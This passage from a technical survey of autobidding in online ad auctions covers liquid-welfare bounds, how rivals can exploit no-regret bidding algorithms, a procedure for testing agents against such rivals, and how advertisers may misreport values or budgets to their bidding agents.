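In second-price auctions, low regret guarantees nothing about liquid welfare. Gaitonde and colleagues show this with two bidders. In a version with 10,000 slots, a poor bidder values each slot at 2 and has a budget of 100. A rich bidder values each slot at 1 and has a budget of 10,000. The poor bidder always bids 2, the rich one always bids 0, and the poor bidder wins every slot for free. The rich bidder has no regret, since winning would mean paying 2 for a slot it values at 1. Liquid welfare is 100, but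 it would be 10,000 if the rich bidder won every slot. Reducing the poor bidder's budget makes the ratio between these two figures arbitrarily large.

The μ rule avoids this outcome. A rich bidder that spends nothing keeps μ at zero and bids its full value of 1, so the poor bidder has to pay 1 per slot and can afford only 100 slots. A first-price auction also prevents this outcome, because the poor bidder would have to pay the high bids it uses to keep its rival away.

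### Exact bounds for equilibria

Kroll and colleagues found the exact worst case for several auction formats when all items sell at the same time. Their bidders maximize utility and must stay within budget on average, and the bids form a coarse correlated equilibrium. The table gives the optimal liquid welfare divided by the liquid welfare of the worst such equilibrium.

| Format | Without budgets | With budgets | Share of optimum secured with budgets |
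|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 1.582 | 2.188 | 46% |
| Second-price* | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Generalized second-price* | 2.310 | 2.582 | 39% |
| Uniform-price* | 2.188 | 2.188 | 46% |
| All-pay | 2 | 3 | 33% |

*Assumes no overbidding, in a sense explained below.

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid, even if it loses. A uniform-price auction sells many identical units, and winners pay the highest losing bid for each. Colini-Baldeschi and co-authors had already found the 2.188 figure for simultaneous first-price auctions. Kroll and colleagues derive it in a new way and extend it to first-price auctions with a single multiplier per bidder, first-price auctions for ranked advertising slots, and discriminatory auctions.

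If each bidder names one price and a quantity, and budgets are unlimited, the discriminatory auction has a better worst case (1.582) than the uniform-price auction (2.188). The two formats have the same worst case when bidders have budgets.

Kroll and colleagues use a linear program, which finds the smallest total that satisfies a set of linear inequalities, because checking every possible joint distribution of bids would be infeasible. The program uses only a few averages for each bidder i. For first-price auctions, these are the bidder's contribution to liquid welfare LWᵢ, its payment Pᵢ, its contribution Vᵢ in the best allocation, and the rival bids Dᵢ it would have to displace to get that allocation.

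If a bidder's value reaches its budget, then LWᵢ ≥ Vᵢ, as in the proof for the μ rule. Any other bidder could have switched to bidding a random fraction of its value. At equilibrium this switch can't be profitable, which gives

LWᵢ ≥ a·Vᵢ − c·Dᵢ + Pᵢ, with a = c·(1 − e^(−1/c))

for any positive c. In a first-price auction, the winners pay the bids that keep others out, so the sum of all Dᵢ is at most the sum of all Pᵢ. Finally, each Pᵢ is at most LWᵢ. Together, these inequalities give

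OPT ≤ max(1/a, 1 + c/a) · LW

At c = 0.543, a is 0.457 and both terms equal 2.188. The 1 in the second term comes from bidders who reach their budgets. The jeweler shows why these bidders add to the loss, since it can contribute only the $100 it spends, and that spending also keeps the poster shop out. Without budgets, the second term is c/a, and setting c = 1 gives 1.582.

A bidder with a small budget might not be able to afford to switch to a new bid. The proof therefore has the bidder switch only with a certain probability and otherwise stay out, so that its average payment fits its budget. This works because the model limits only average spending.

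### Why the bounds differ

Some of these results appear to contradict one another, but they rest on different assumptions.

| Bidders | Auctions | Budget limit | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use the μ rule | First-price, second-price or generalized second-price, in sequence | Hard | 2 |
| Any no-regret method | First-price, in sequence | Hard | Between 2 and 2.41 |
| Any no-regret method | Second-price, in sequence | Hard | Unbounded |
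| Utility maximizers in a coarse correlated equilibrium | First-price, all at once | On average | 2.188 |
| Utility maximizers in a coarse correlated equilibrium, without overbidding | Second-price, all at once | On average | 2 |

The sharpest apparent conflict, between the last row and the unbounded loss in sequential second-price auctions, comes from two meanings of "no overbidding". In the unbounded example, the poor bidder never bids more than a slot is worth to it. Kroll and colleagues instead require that a bidder's winning bids add up, on average, to no more than its contribution to liquid welfare, which cannot exceed its budget. The poor bidder's winning bids add up to 20,000 and its budget is 100, so their condition excludes the example. They need a condition like this because bidders in second-price auctions can block rivals with high bids that they never have to pay. A platform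 that only forbids bids above value does not guarantee that this condition holds.

For generalized second-price auctions, the factor is 2 under the μ rule and 2.582 for coarse correlated equilibria, which give bidders more freedom and so include bad outcomes that the μ rule avoids. An operator who can prescribe the rule therefore gets a better guarantee than one who knows only that the bidders have low regret. The type of equilibrium also matters, since Voudouris proved in 2019 that pure Nash equilibria of this auction with budgets have a worst-case factor of exactly 2.

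The 2.188 figure for first-price auctions does not replace the earlier 2.41, because the two results treat budgets differently. Fikioris and Tardos use hard budgets and cap each bidder's value in every possible outcome, while Kroll and colleagues cap the bidder's average value. Suppose a bidder with a budget of 10 wins slots worth 20 half the time and nothing otherwise. It contributes 10 if the cap applies to the average, but only 5 on average if the cap applies to each outcome. Fikioris and Tardos therefore need each bidder's guarantee to hold with high probability, since a bidder with a good average could still win nothing in many outcomes.

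Selling items in sequence also lets bidders plan ahead, because a bid in one auction can change what rivals do in later ones. When each extra win is worth less to a bidder than the last, the best achievable value can exceed the value in a fully strategic equilibrium of sequential first-price auctions by an unbounded factor, even without budgets. But Fikioris and Tardos prove a bound of about 2.62 for no-regret bidders with such values. These bidders are less sophisticated than the fully strategic ones, because their regret is measured with rivals' bids held fixed and they need not plan for how rivals will react.

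The bidders' objective affects the worst-case loss most when each bidder uses a single multiplier in first-price auctions. According to Kroll and colleagues, Liaw, Mehta and Zhu showed in 2024 that this loss grows in proportion to the number of bidders for value maximizers with budgets. For utility maximizers with average budgets, it stays at a factor of 2.188. Value maximizers with return targets but no budgets lose nothing at a Nash equilibrium, so the value maximizers' loss comes from their budgets.

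The guarantee for the μ rule doesn't depend on what the owners want. Even if they are all value maximizers, the market achieves at least half the optimum as long as their agents follow the rule and never bid above value. The unbounded loss can arise when each agent can choose whichever multiplier wins it the most value.

### What liquid welfare leaves out

By the ordinary sum of values, the jeweler's market has the best possible outcome, with the jeweler getting $10,000 of value. The allocation with the highest liquid welfare would move 9,900 slots to the poster shop. The jeweler would lose $9,900 of value and the poster shop would gain $99, for a total of $199. Whether the market lost half the achievable welfare therefore depends on whether to count value that a bidder could never pay for. If the jeweler's budget reflects a shortage of cash, the ordinary sum may describe the loss better.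 If the jeweler has overestimated what its advertising is worth, liquid welfare is the safer measure.

Liquid welfare also does not account for payments. If the poster shop had not bid, the jeweler would have won the same 10,000 slots for free. Liquid welfare would still be $100, but revenue would fall from $100 to zero. A guarantee of half the optimal liquid welfare therefore does not ensure any revenue for the seller. Under the μ rule, low revenue implies high liquid welfare, because the two together must be close to or above the optimal liquid welfare. The choice of auction format also affects revenue separately from liquid welfare.

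The division of gains among bidders doesn't affect the measure either. The jeweler contributes $100 and the poster shop nothing, but the total would be the same if each contributed $50. All the bounds above apply to such totals, so an advertiser can get nothing even in a market that meets its guarantee. One has to look at an agent's own regret to tell whether it served its owner well.

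## Testing whether a rival can exploit the agent

An agent can have low regret against the bids its rivals made and still be exploited, because a rival may have chosen those bids to mislead it. The proportional controller is especially easy to predict, since anyone who knows its settings and past payments can work out its next multiplier.

Theorists study this as a contest between a learner, which follows a learning algorithm, and an optimizer, a rival that knows the algorithm and plans against it over all T rounds. The optimizer can be a competing bidder or a seller that sets reserve prices. (Owners can mislead their own agents too, but for other reasons.)

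### What a leader can earn

Suppose the rival announces a strategy, which may be randomized, and the learner then chooses its best response. The most the rival can earn per round is its Stackelberg value. This is never less than its payoff in a Nash equilibrium, because it could announce its equilibrium strategy.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that a rival can earn about the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. The rival plays the same strategy in every round, and the learner gradually finds the best response. An algorithm therefore counts as manipulable only if, in some game, a rival can earn more than this over T rounds, by a total that grows in proportion to T.

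Many common algorithms are manipulable. The following game is adapted from theirs. Each cell gives the rival's payoff and then the learner's.

| | Learner: Left | Learner: Middle | Learner: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival: Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Rival: Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The rival would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, which gives the rival −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no response gives it more than 0 on average. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

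Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, starting with Left. The rival plays Top for 500 rounds, then Bottom for 500. At the switch, Left has a total of 50, Right 0 and Middle −500. Left then loses 1 per round, so after 50 more rounds the learner moves to Right. Middle would now be the better choice, but its total is −450 and doesn't reach 0 until the last round. The learner therefore stays with Right for 450 rounds, and the rival earns 900.

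The learner ends with no regret. It earned 50 and lost 50, for a total of 0. Playing Left throughout would have lost 450, and playing either of the other actions throughout would have earned 0.

Deng and co-authors prove that the same plan works against any "mean-based" algorithm, one that rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is well below the best. This class includes multiplicative weights, a standard method that makes actions with higher past payoffs exponentially more likely. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a 2018 result by Braverman and co-authors showing that a seller in an auction can take the entire surplus of a buyer that bids with a mean-based algorithm.

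### Swap regret

Swap regret measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing each action, wherever it played that action, with the best substitute. If aₜ is the action in round t and uₜ the learner's payoff, then

swap regret = max over π of Σ [uₜ(π(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)]

where π is any rule that assigns a substitute to each action. In the example, the rule "play Middle wherever you played Right" would have gained 450, because the rival played Bottom in all of those rounds. Ordinary regret misses this because it also charges Middle for its losses in the first half.

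The plan would not have worked against a learner with low swap regret. As Hartline explains, such a learner in effect starts a new record when it moves to Right, and this record soon shows that Middle is better.

Low swap regret protects a learner in any game without budgets. Among the rounds in which the learner plays a given action, that action must be close to a best response to the rival's mix of actions in those rounds, or the learner would have gained by swapping it for another. The rival therefore earns at most about its Stackelberg value in each such group of rounds, and so overall. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that low swap regret is also necessary. If an algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a rival earns at least R/2 more than its Stackelberg value. If the learner has only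 two actions, low ordinary regret is enough, because it implies low swap regret.

How low an agent's swap regret must be to prevent exploitation depends on the game's payoffs. Hartline gives a game in which a learner's mistake can lower its own payoff slightly but raise the rival's a lot. If the mistake lowers the learner's payoff by 0.01 and raises the rival's by 1, an average swap regret of 0.001 lets the rival earn 0.1 per round above a Stackelberg value of 0. Bidders with private values also need a stronger condition than low swap regret.

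An owner may not always want this protection. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) point out in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* that in some games both sides gain when the learner can be manipulated.

### What a budget changes

A learner with a budget cannot guarantee low regret against every sequence of rival bids, let alone low swap regret, because of the spend-or-save dilemma. A budget also changes what a rival can earn as a leader, even if the learner always responds perfectly.

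Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos illustrate this with a game in which the rival and the learner each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gains 3 and the rival pays 3. If both choose B, each gains 1 and nobody pays. If they choose differently, neither gains or pays anything. The rival's budget rate is 1/2, and the learner has no budget.

Suppose first that the rival uses a single strategy and plays A with probability x. The learner responds with A only if 3x is at least 1 − x, which means x is at least 1/4. But the rival would then pay at least 0.75 per round, which it cannot afford. So the learner plays B, and the rival does best by always playing B too, gaining 1 per round.

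The rival can do better by changing strategy partway through. It has a budget of 300 for 600 rounds. It plays A for the first 100 rounds, gaining 300 and paying 300, then B for the remaining 500, gaining 500 and paying nothing. Its total gain is 800, or 4/3 per round. If it instead played A in 100 randomly chosen rounds, it would gain only 500, because the learner couldn't tell which rounds they were and would always respond with B.

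The learner also gets 800 instead of 600, so the rival hasn't exploited it. A fair benchmark for budgeted games has to allow such changes of strategy. The Budgeted Stackelberg Equilibrium (BSE) is the rival's best plan when it can divide the rounds into phases, use one strategy in each and keep its total spending within budget, while the learner best-responds in every phase. Its value per round is

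BSE = max [q·U₁ + (1−q)·U₂] subject to q·P₁ + (1−q)·P₂ ≤ ρ

where q is the share of rounds in the first phase, and Uᵢ and Pᵢ are the rival's average gain and payment in phase i. If the learner has a budget as well, its best response in each phase is the best it can do while spending no more than its own budget rate.

A rival with one budget needs at most two phases. It chooses what share of the rounds to give each possible strategy, which is a linear program with two constraints, since the shares must add up to 1 and average spending must stay within the budget. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more nonzero variables than constraints. With k budgets, such as separate limits on money and computing time, there are k + 1 constraints, so the rival needs at most k + 1 phases. With no budget, one strategy is enough, and the BSE is the ordinary Stackelberg value.

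A rival can also gain from using phases in auctions. In a second-price example from the same paper, the rival values every slot at 1, while the learner values a third of the slots at 1/2 and the rest at 1. The learner's budget rate is 1 and the rival's is 1/8. The rival can win at most one slot in seven with a single strategy, but one in six with two phases. It spends at twice its budget rate for half the rounds, winning only slots that the learner values at 1/2, and wins nothing in the other half.

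### The controller's guarantee

The main theorem of Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos concerns two value maximizers with budgets who meet in T second-price auctions. Each round's pair of values comes from the same distribution, independently of earlier rounds. The learner runs the proportional controller with step size η and starts with a multiplier no higher than its budget rate. Whatever the rival does within its budget, its expected total value is at most

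BSE·T + O(T·√η + 1/η)

When the step size η is of order T^(−2/3), both error terms are of order T^(2/3). If we ignore constants and assume values are at most 1, the bound on the rival's extra gain is 0.046 per auction over 10,000 auctions and 0.01 over a million. The more common step size of 1/√T would raise the bound to T^(3/4), or about 0.03 per auction over a million.

The proof relies on the fact that a single number, the multiplier λ, describes the learner's state. The rival benefits when λ is low because it can then win slots cheaply. The proof assigns each λ a potential G(λ), which is high when λ is low and falls as λ rises. It also charges the rival a suitably chosen price μ for each unit of money it spends. With τ rounds left, the most the rival can still earn after this charge is at most

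A·τ + G(λ)/η

where A is barely above BSE − μ·ρ, the benchmark minus the charge for spending the rival's full budget rate ρ. A rival that stays within its budget pays at most μ·ρ per round in charges on average, so adding this amount back gives a limit on its actual value.

To earn more than A in a round after the charge, the rival has to let the learner underspend, typically by winning slots itself. The controller then raises λ, and the fall in potential cancels the extra gain. The rival can push λ back down by making the learner pay more, but this means giving up value. Because λ moves along a line, it can return only by retracing its path, so the rival cannot profit from moving it back and forth. Over the whole run, the rival's extra gain is at most the initial potential plus small errors from λ moving in steps.

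Choosing G is the difficult part. The natural choice can have sudden changes in slope, so the researchers smooth it by averaging over short intervals, which is why the bound is T^(2/3). In an example with uniformly distributed values, the slope changes gradually and their argument gives a bound of order √T.

In the same example, a rival can hurt the learner without exceeding the benchmark. Both bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each has a budget rate of 1. If both scale their values by the same multiplier, each wins a value of 0.33 per round. As a leader, the rival can get 0.36 by bidding aggressively even for slots that are worthless to it. This makes the learner pay more for what it wins, so the learner's multiplier drops from 6 to about 4.8 and the slots the rival wants become cheaper. The learner's value falls to about 0.29, a loss of 12%.

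The theorem limits the rival's gain but does not limit the learner's loss. If every win is worth the same, however, Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues show that the learner is guaranteed a share of wins in proportion to its budget.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes that the learner's values are either zero or not too small compared with the rival's. Values in whole cents satisfy this condition. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos give an example that violates it, in which the rival values every slot at 1, while the learner values half the slots at 1 and most of the others at almost nothing. The benchmark is 1/4 per round, which the rival reaches by winning the slots that the learner values at almost nothing for half the rounds and then running out of money.

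The rival can do better by holding back a little money and bidding a tiny fixed amount in the later rounds. The learner underspends and keeps raising λ, but multiplying a near-zero value by λ still gives a bid below the rival's. In simulations of 100,000 to 10 million rounds, the rival earned close to 0.49 per round in the most extreme case, nearly twice the benchmark. In theory the extra gain per round eventually vanishes, but halving it in that case would take about 2^300 times as many rounds.

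The learner loses little here because the slots it gives up are nearly worthless to it. Rounding its values to whole cents would restore the guarantee, but mainly by raising the benchmark, since these slots would then count as free for the rival.

In first-price auctions, the theorem holds only if the learner's best response in the benchmark is also restricted to a single multiplier. The learner may do better with a more flexible bidding rule, so the benchmark can already include gains that the rival makes because of this restriction.

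The guarantee also doesn't extend to every algorithm that adapts quickly. Online gradient descent keeps a probability for each action and, after every round, shifts probability toward the actions that would have earned more. With a suitable step size, its regret is of order √T on every stretch of rounds, but Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos show that a rival can still exploit it, even without budgets.

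In the game, each side picks 1, 2 or 3. The rival earns 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise. The learner earns 1 for picking the number after the rival's (1 comes after 3), 1/2 for picking the other non-matching number, and 0 for a match. The rival's Stackelberg value is 1/3, which it gets by picking uniformly at random.

Suppose the learner is picking 1. The rival picks 1 too, and the learner drifts toward 2. Once the learner has fully moved to 2, the rival switches to 2, and the learner drifts toward 3. During each move, the chance of a match falls steadily from 1 to 0, so the rival earns 1/2 on average. In a simulation of 100,000 rounds, it averaged 0.498. The learner's probabilities move around a triangle and return to their starting point without backtracking, which a single multiplier cannot do. A bidding agent that shifts probability among three preset strategies could have the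 same weakness.

### Safety in other budgeted games

In an auction, the controller has to find only one number. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, ask whether a learner can be safe in every game with budgets. No deterministic learner can be. Suppose each side shows heads or tails, and the rival wins when the coins differ. A rival that can predict the learner's choices wins every round, although its Stackelberg value is only 1/2.

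Their learner therefore randomizes. In each round, it forecasts how likely each outcome is and plays the best response that its budget allows. The forecasts are calibrated to its own responses, meaning that across the rounds when it played the same response, the predicted frequencies of outcomes match the actual ones. A rival then cannot gain by behaving differently whenever the learner plays a particular response.

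When the learner has a budget, this kind of calibration prevents manipulation but doesn't ensure good performance. Forecasting errors can cancel out so that the learner never tries an action it could afford on average, though not in every round. The algorithm therefore also tracks errors in predicted costs, giving them more weight when money is tight.

With both corrections, no rival, with or without a budget, can earn more than BSE·T plus a term of order √T. If the rival keeps to one strategy on each of a few long stretches, the learner's regret on every stretch is also of order √T.

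The algorithm is still not a replacement for the controller. The learner must see what each of its actions would have earned and cost, and many auction platforms don't reveal this. Each rule for turning values into bids would also count as a separate action, so there would be infinitely many actions, or exponentially many if the learner rounded its bids. Even small games require heavy computation. The version in the proof takes up to 50·T³ inner steps in each round, which is about six trillion in each round for a day of 5,000 auctions.

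### A test procedure

A builder can test an agent by simulating it against rivals that know its algorithm. The test needs a distribution of values for both sides and a budget for each. The builder can take the values from logs, but may have to assume the rival's.

The tester first computes the benchmark. For value maximizers in a second-price auction, the tester has the rival bid λ·w(v), where λ is the learner's current multiplier, v is the rival's value and w is the rule being tested. The learner then wins the same slots at any λ, and every payment is proportional to λ. One pass through the data with λ = 1 gives the learner's average payment, and dividing the learner's budget rate by this payment gives the λ at which it would settle. The tester records the rival's average value and spending at that λ, repeats this for many rules and random mixtures of them, and then finds the best combination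 of two that fits the rival's budget. The value of that combination approximates the BSE. If the search misses good rules, the estimate will be too low, and the test may raise a false alarm.

The next step is to run the agent against rivals that try to beat the benchmark.

| Rival strategy | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Follow the benchmark's two phases, in either order | Whether the rival gains from a slow start or a slow response to the switch |
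| Alternate between bidding just below the learner and buying cheaply, with periods from well below to well above 1/η rounds | Whether frequent switching keeps the learner from settling |
| Switch whenever the learner's state reaches a chosen point | Whether the rival can lead it around a loop |
| Compete early, then bid a tiny fixed amount | Whether the learner's near-zero values create an opening |

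Testing the agent against a list of rival strategies can reveal a weakness but cannot prove that there is none. For the proportional controller, a builder can also calculate a ceiling on what a rival could earn, because λ is the controller's only state. Dynamic programming works backward from the last round to find the rival's best bidding rule for each λ and number of rounds left. The rival's reward in each round is its value minus μ times its payment, where μ is a penalty on each dollar spent. Adding μ times the rival's total budget to the result gives a ceiling for any rival within that budget, apart from rounding errors. The builder can try several values of μ and keep the lowest ceiling. An agent that tracks many numbers has too many states for this method. A rival trained by reinforcement learning can still search for attacks on such an agent, but failing to find one is only weak evidence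 that none exists.

The builder should repeat the test with 10,000, 100,000 and a million auctions, resetting the step size each time. If the rival's excess over the benchmark is of order T^(2/3), the excess per auction should fall by roughly half with each tenfold increase in the number of auctions. If it hardly falls, as in the example with near-zero values, a rival can exploit the agent in practice, even if the excess per auction would vanish in the limit.

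In first-price auctions, it helps to compute the benchmark twice, once with the learner limited to a single multiplier and once with the learner using its best bidding rule of any form. The difference is how much the rival gains because the learner uses pacing.

The builder should also compare the learner's value in each run with its value when the rival runs the same controller. In the example with uniform values, the rival stays exactly at the benchmark while the learner loses 12%, so a test that measured only the rival's excess would miss the loss.

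## Deciding what to tell one's own agent

A bidding agent bids using figures its owner enters, such as a value per sale, a budget or a return target, and these need not be true. If the shoe shop earns $30 on a sale but enters $60, its agent learns to bid as if each sale were worth $60, and the rival agents adapt to those bids. The shop's profit or loss still depends on the $30 it actually earns per sale.

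In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) were among the first to study this choice in auctions. They treat it as a game between the owners, called the metagame. Each owner reports a value to its agent once, the agents play many rounds, and the owner's payoff is its average gain, calculated with its true value. They study two bidders with fixed values and no budgets, whose agents never bid above the reported value.

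### Exaggerating in a second-price auction

Suppose the owners report values of 1 and 0.5 for a single slot, and both agents use multiplicative weights. If both agents bid the reported values, the first agent would win every round and pay 0.5. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, it wins almost every round but pays only about 0.27 on average.

Both agents start by bidding at random. The first soon learns that bids above 0.5 always win, and it stops bidding lower. From then on the second agent loses whatever it bids, so it learns nothing more and its bids stay spread from 0 to 0.5. An even spread would give an average price of 0.25. The actual average is slightly higher because the second agent won a few early rounds, mostly with high bids, and these bids kept some extra weight. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that with multiplicative weights the higher reporter ends up always winning, at an average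 price below the lower report.

Suppose the first owner's true value is only 0.4. It almost always loses if it reports 0.4, but if it reports 1, it wins almost every round and gains about 0.13 each time, although the other owner values the slot more. A higher report would bring the price closer to 0.25, because the agent would make even fewer early bids below 0.5.

The rival can't easily win the slot back. If it reported 5, its agent would win, but the first agent's losing bids would then be spread between 0 and 1, so the rival would pay at least 0.5 on average, which is all the slot is worth to it. Exaggeration can also backfire on the first owner. If the rival had reported 0.9, the first owner would pay at least 0.45 on average for a slot worth 0.4. Before exaggerating, an owner therefore needs to know that the rival's report is less than about twice the owner's true value. Many pairs of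 reports are equilibria of this game, and Kolumbus and Nisan conclude that they cannot predict the seller's revenue.

Their simulations show a similar pattern in generalized second-price auctions. It also appears with follow-the-perturbed-leader, a method that adds random noise to each bid's total past payoff and picks the bid with the highest result. They expect revenue to fall less in markets with many advertisers and varying values, but did not test this.

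### Reporting the truth in a first-price auction

When the same two agents meet in a first-price auction, their bids settle near 0.5. The first agent wins and pays roughly what the second owner reported as their value.

Low regret alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose both owners value the slot at 1, and the agents always bid the same amount, choosing 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often. Each wins half the rounds and gains about 0.27 per round, and no fixed bid would do noticeably better. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the seller gets 0.46 on average instead of 1.

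Mean-based learners can't stay there, because they drop bids that have clearly done worse than others. A bid of 0.01 would have done better than a bid of 0, because it wins outright whenever the rival bids 0 and does equally well otherwise. The agents therefore stop bidding 0, which leaves 0.46 as the lowest bid in use, and 0.47 does better than that for the same reason. This continues until the bids are within a step or two of the lower reported value, so the same property that exposes these learners to a planning rival protects the seller here.

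Since the winner pays roughly the other owner's report, an owner's report affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Reporting the true value is therefore optimal, for the same reason as in a one-off second-price auction. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for any two mean-based learners, provided the long-run distribution of bids converges. The distribution did converge in their simulations with multiplicative weights, though very slowly when the two values were equal.

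### Two slots and a high report

The result for a single slot does not carry over to first-price auctions with several slots. Kolumbus and Nisan consider two slots, where the lower draws half as many clicks as the upper. Each owner's true value is 1 for the upper slot and 0.5 for the lower, so the two slots together are worth 1.5 per round.

If both owners report truthfully, the agents outbid each other in small steps until the upper slot costs about 0.5. At that price, winning the upper slot is no better than taking the lower one for free, so one agent drops its bid to 0 and the bids start rising again. Each owner gains about 0.52 per round.

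If the reports differ, the agent with the lower report either roughly matches its rival's bid or bids close to 0. In the simulations, the share of rounds in which it matches is about the lower report divided by the higher one. If one owner reports a very large value, the other's agent therefore bids 0 almost all the time and gets the lower slot for free, a gain of 0.5. The first agent gets the upper slot. Its bids range from 0 to half the lower report w, with an average of

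(1 − ln 2) · w ≈ 0.31w

In the equilibrium between owners, w is about 0.54. The first owner pays 1/6 on average and gains 5/6.

| Case | Share kept by owners | Share paid to seller |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of a single auction | 67% | 33% |
| Learning agents, truthful reports | 69% | 31% |
| Learning agents, strategic reports | 89% | 11% |

Kolumbus and Nisan call the last outcome implicit collusion, although the owners never communicate. They calculated the 89% from formulas that fit their simulations closely, but they have not proved that the agents must bid this way. The figure also depends on a misreport that gains its owner very little. By the same formulas, when the rival reports 2, reporting 0.54 instead of the true value of 1 raises an owner's payoff only from 0.51 to 0.53, and the advantage vanishes as the rival's report grows. If the owner reported truthfully against a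 very high rival report, the two owners would keep about 80%.

Each owner would prefer to be the one with the high report. If both report very high values, both lose money.

### Understating a budget

Owners can also misstate their budgets. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) studies a platform that sells slots in first-price auctions. Each owner reports a budget and a maximum bid, either of which can be unlimited. The agents maximize value within these limits and reach the first-price pacing equilibrium, which is essentially unique. The paper does not model how the agents learn.

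An owner may be unable to describe its true preferences fully to its agent, even if it wants to, because they can be more complicated than the entry form allows. For example, each extra click may be worth less than the last, and each extra dollar spent may hurt more. Adding a return target to the form would not help, since in this equilibrium it has the same effect as a maximum bid.

One of their examples has two owners and two slots. Each owner values its favorite slot at 1 and the other at 0.5, has a true budget of 0.5, and counts unspent money as gain. With truthful budgets, each wins its favorite slot for 0.5. But the second agent bids only 0.25 on the first owner's favorite slot, so the first owner can declare a budget of 0.25, still win the slot, and raise its gain from 0.5 to 0.75.

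The second owner can then do the same. In the table, the owners take turns choosing the budget that gains them most.

| Change | Price of slot 1 | Price of slot 2 | Gain, owner 1 | Gain, owner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both declare 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Owner 1 declares 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Owner 2 declares 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Owner 1 declares 0.063 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
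| Owner 2 declares 0.031 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Owner 1 declares 0.185 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 1.10 | 0.40 |

In the last row, the second owner declares such a small budget that the first owner gains by raising its own declared budget and also buying more than half of the second slot. Feng and colleagues prove that this market has no pure Nash equilibrium, so no pair of fixed declarations is stable.

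Understating pays here because the owners count unspent money as gain. For value maximizers with budgets, truthful declarations are an equilibrium in this model.

### How much value strategic budgets can cost

When the metagame has a pure Nash equilibrium, Feng and colleagues prove that its liquid welfare, measured by the owners' true preferences, is at least half the optimum, and that no better general bound is possible. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* gives the same worst case for first-price auctions in which budgets are taken as given, so strategic budgets do not worsen it.

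A market with one kind of slot shows where the half comes from. Suppose the owners have ample money but declare limited budgets, and no maximum bid binds. They then share the supply in proportion to their budgets, and the price p of the whole supply is the sum of those budgets. If an owner's rivals declare 1 in total, it needs a budget of 9 to get 90% of the supply and 99 to get 99%. In general, an owner with share x pays for a small additional share at the rate p/(1 − x). At an equilibrium it has no reason to raise its budget, so its value v for the whole supply is at most p/(1 − x). Rearranged, this is

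x·v + p ≥ v

The highest v among the owners is also the optimal liquid welfare. The actual liquid welfare is at least x·v, the value won by the owner with this v, and at least p, the seller's revenue, so it is at least v/2.

The loss can be much smaller. If two owners value the supply at 10 and 8, one equilibrium has them declare budgets of about 2.47 and 1.98. They split the supply 56% to 44% at a price of 4.4, and the total value is 9.1 instead of 10. In another equilibrium, both declare 8 and the first owner buys everything for 8. Both owners gain more in the first equilibrium, and the seller earns less.

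If owners randomize their declarations or don't know one another's preferences, the guarantee from Feng and colleagues falls to a quarter of the optimum. According to Kroll and colleagues, Nguyễn Kim Thang raised this to one half in 2025, and the bound is tight. The one-half bound applies to coarse correlated equilibria, which owners approach if they adjust their declarations by a no-regret method. It allows for budgets and return targets, and for owners who maximize utility, value or anything in between. The weaker guarantee is still useful because it also covers owners for whom each extra dollar spent hurts more than the last.

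*Efficiency of Proportional Mechanisms in Online Auto-Bidding Advertising* (Nguyễn, 2026) uses duality to analyze auctions that divide each item in proportion to the bids, much as the one-slot market above divides its supply in proportion to budgets. Duality turns the planner's problem of maximizing liquid welfare into a second problem, where the value of any feasible solution is an upper bound on the optimum. Nguyễn constructs a feasible solution from the conditions that hold when every bidder has made its best choice. In the one-slot market, p plus the actual liquid welfare is such a bound, and it is at most twice the actual liquid welfare.

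These guarantees depend on the budget field. Feng and colleagues show that if owners can enter only a maximum bid or a return target, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of owners. A budget lets an owner compete for more slots without risking a ruinous bill. Removing the maximum bid leaves all their guarantees intact, so a platform that wants a simpler form should keep the budget.

None of this keeps revenue from falling. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* shows that revenue equals liquid welfare when the agents' declared budgets are their true ones. But in the first five rows of the table of declared budgets, liquid welfare stays at 1 while revenue falls from 1 to 0.09.

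### Before relying on truthful inputs

An owner should first check whether its agent's objective matches its own. If the agent tries to spend the whole budget and the owner would rather keep some of the money, entering the true budget may be a mistake. The owner can try a lower budget for a while and compare the value lost with the money saved. A short trial may overstate the benefit, because rivals can respond later.

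Exaggerating a value is riskier, because whether it helps depends on other owners' reports, which the owner usually can't see. Kolumbus and Nisan found gains in markets with two bidders and fixed values, but their results don't show that exaggerating would help in a large advertising market. Their model doesn't include budgets, but an owner who tries exaggerating should at least set one.

The platform should check how its agents learn as well as which auction it runs. In second-price auctions, owners can gain by exaggerating because the losing agent's bids stay low. Kolumbus and Nisan cite earlier work in which all agents first bid at random for a long period and then learn to bid their reported values. An agent without a budget could also bid its reported value from the start. Either approach would raise the price in the first example to 0.5, and the owner with a value of 0.4 would no longer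 gain by reporting 1.

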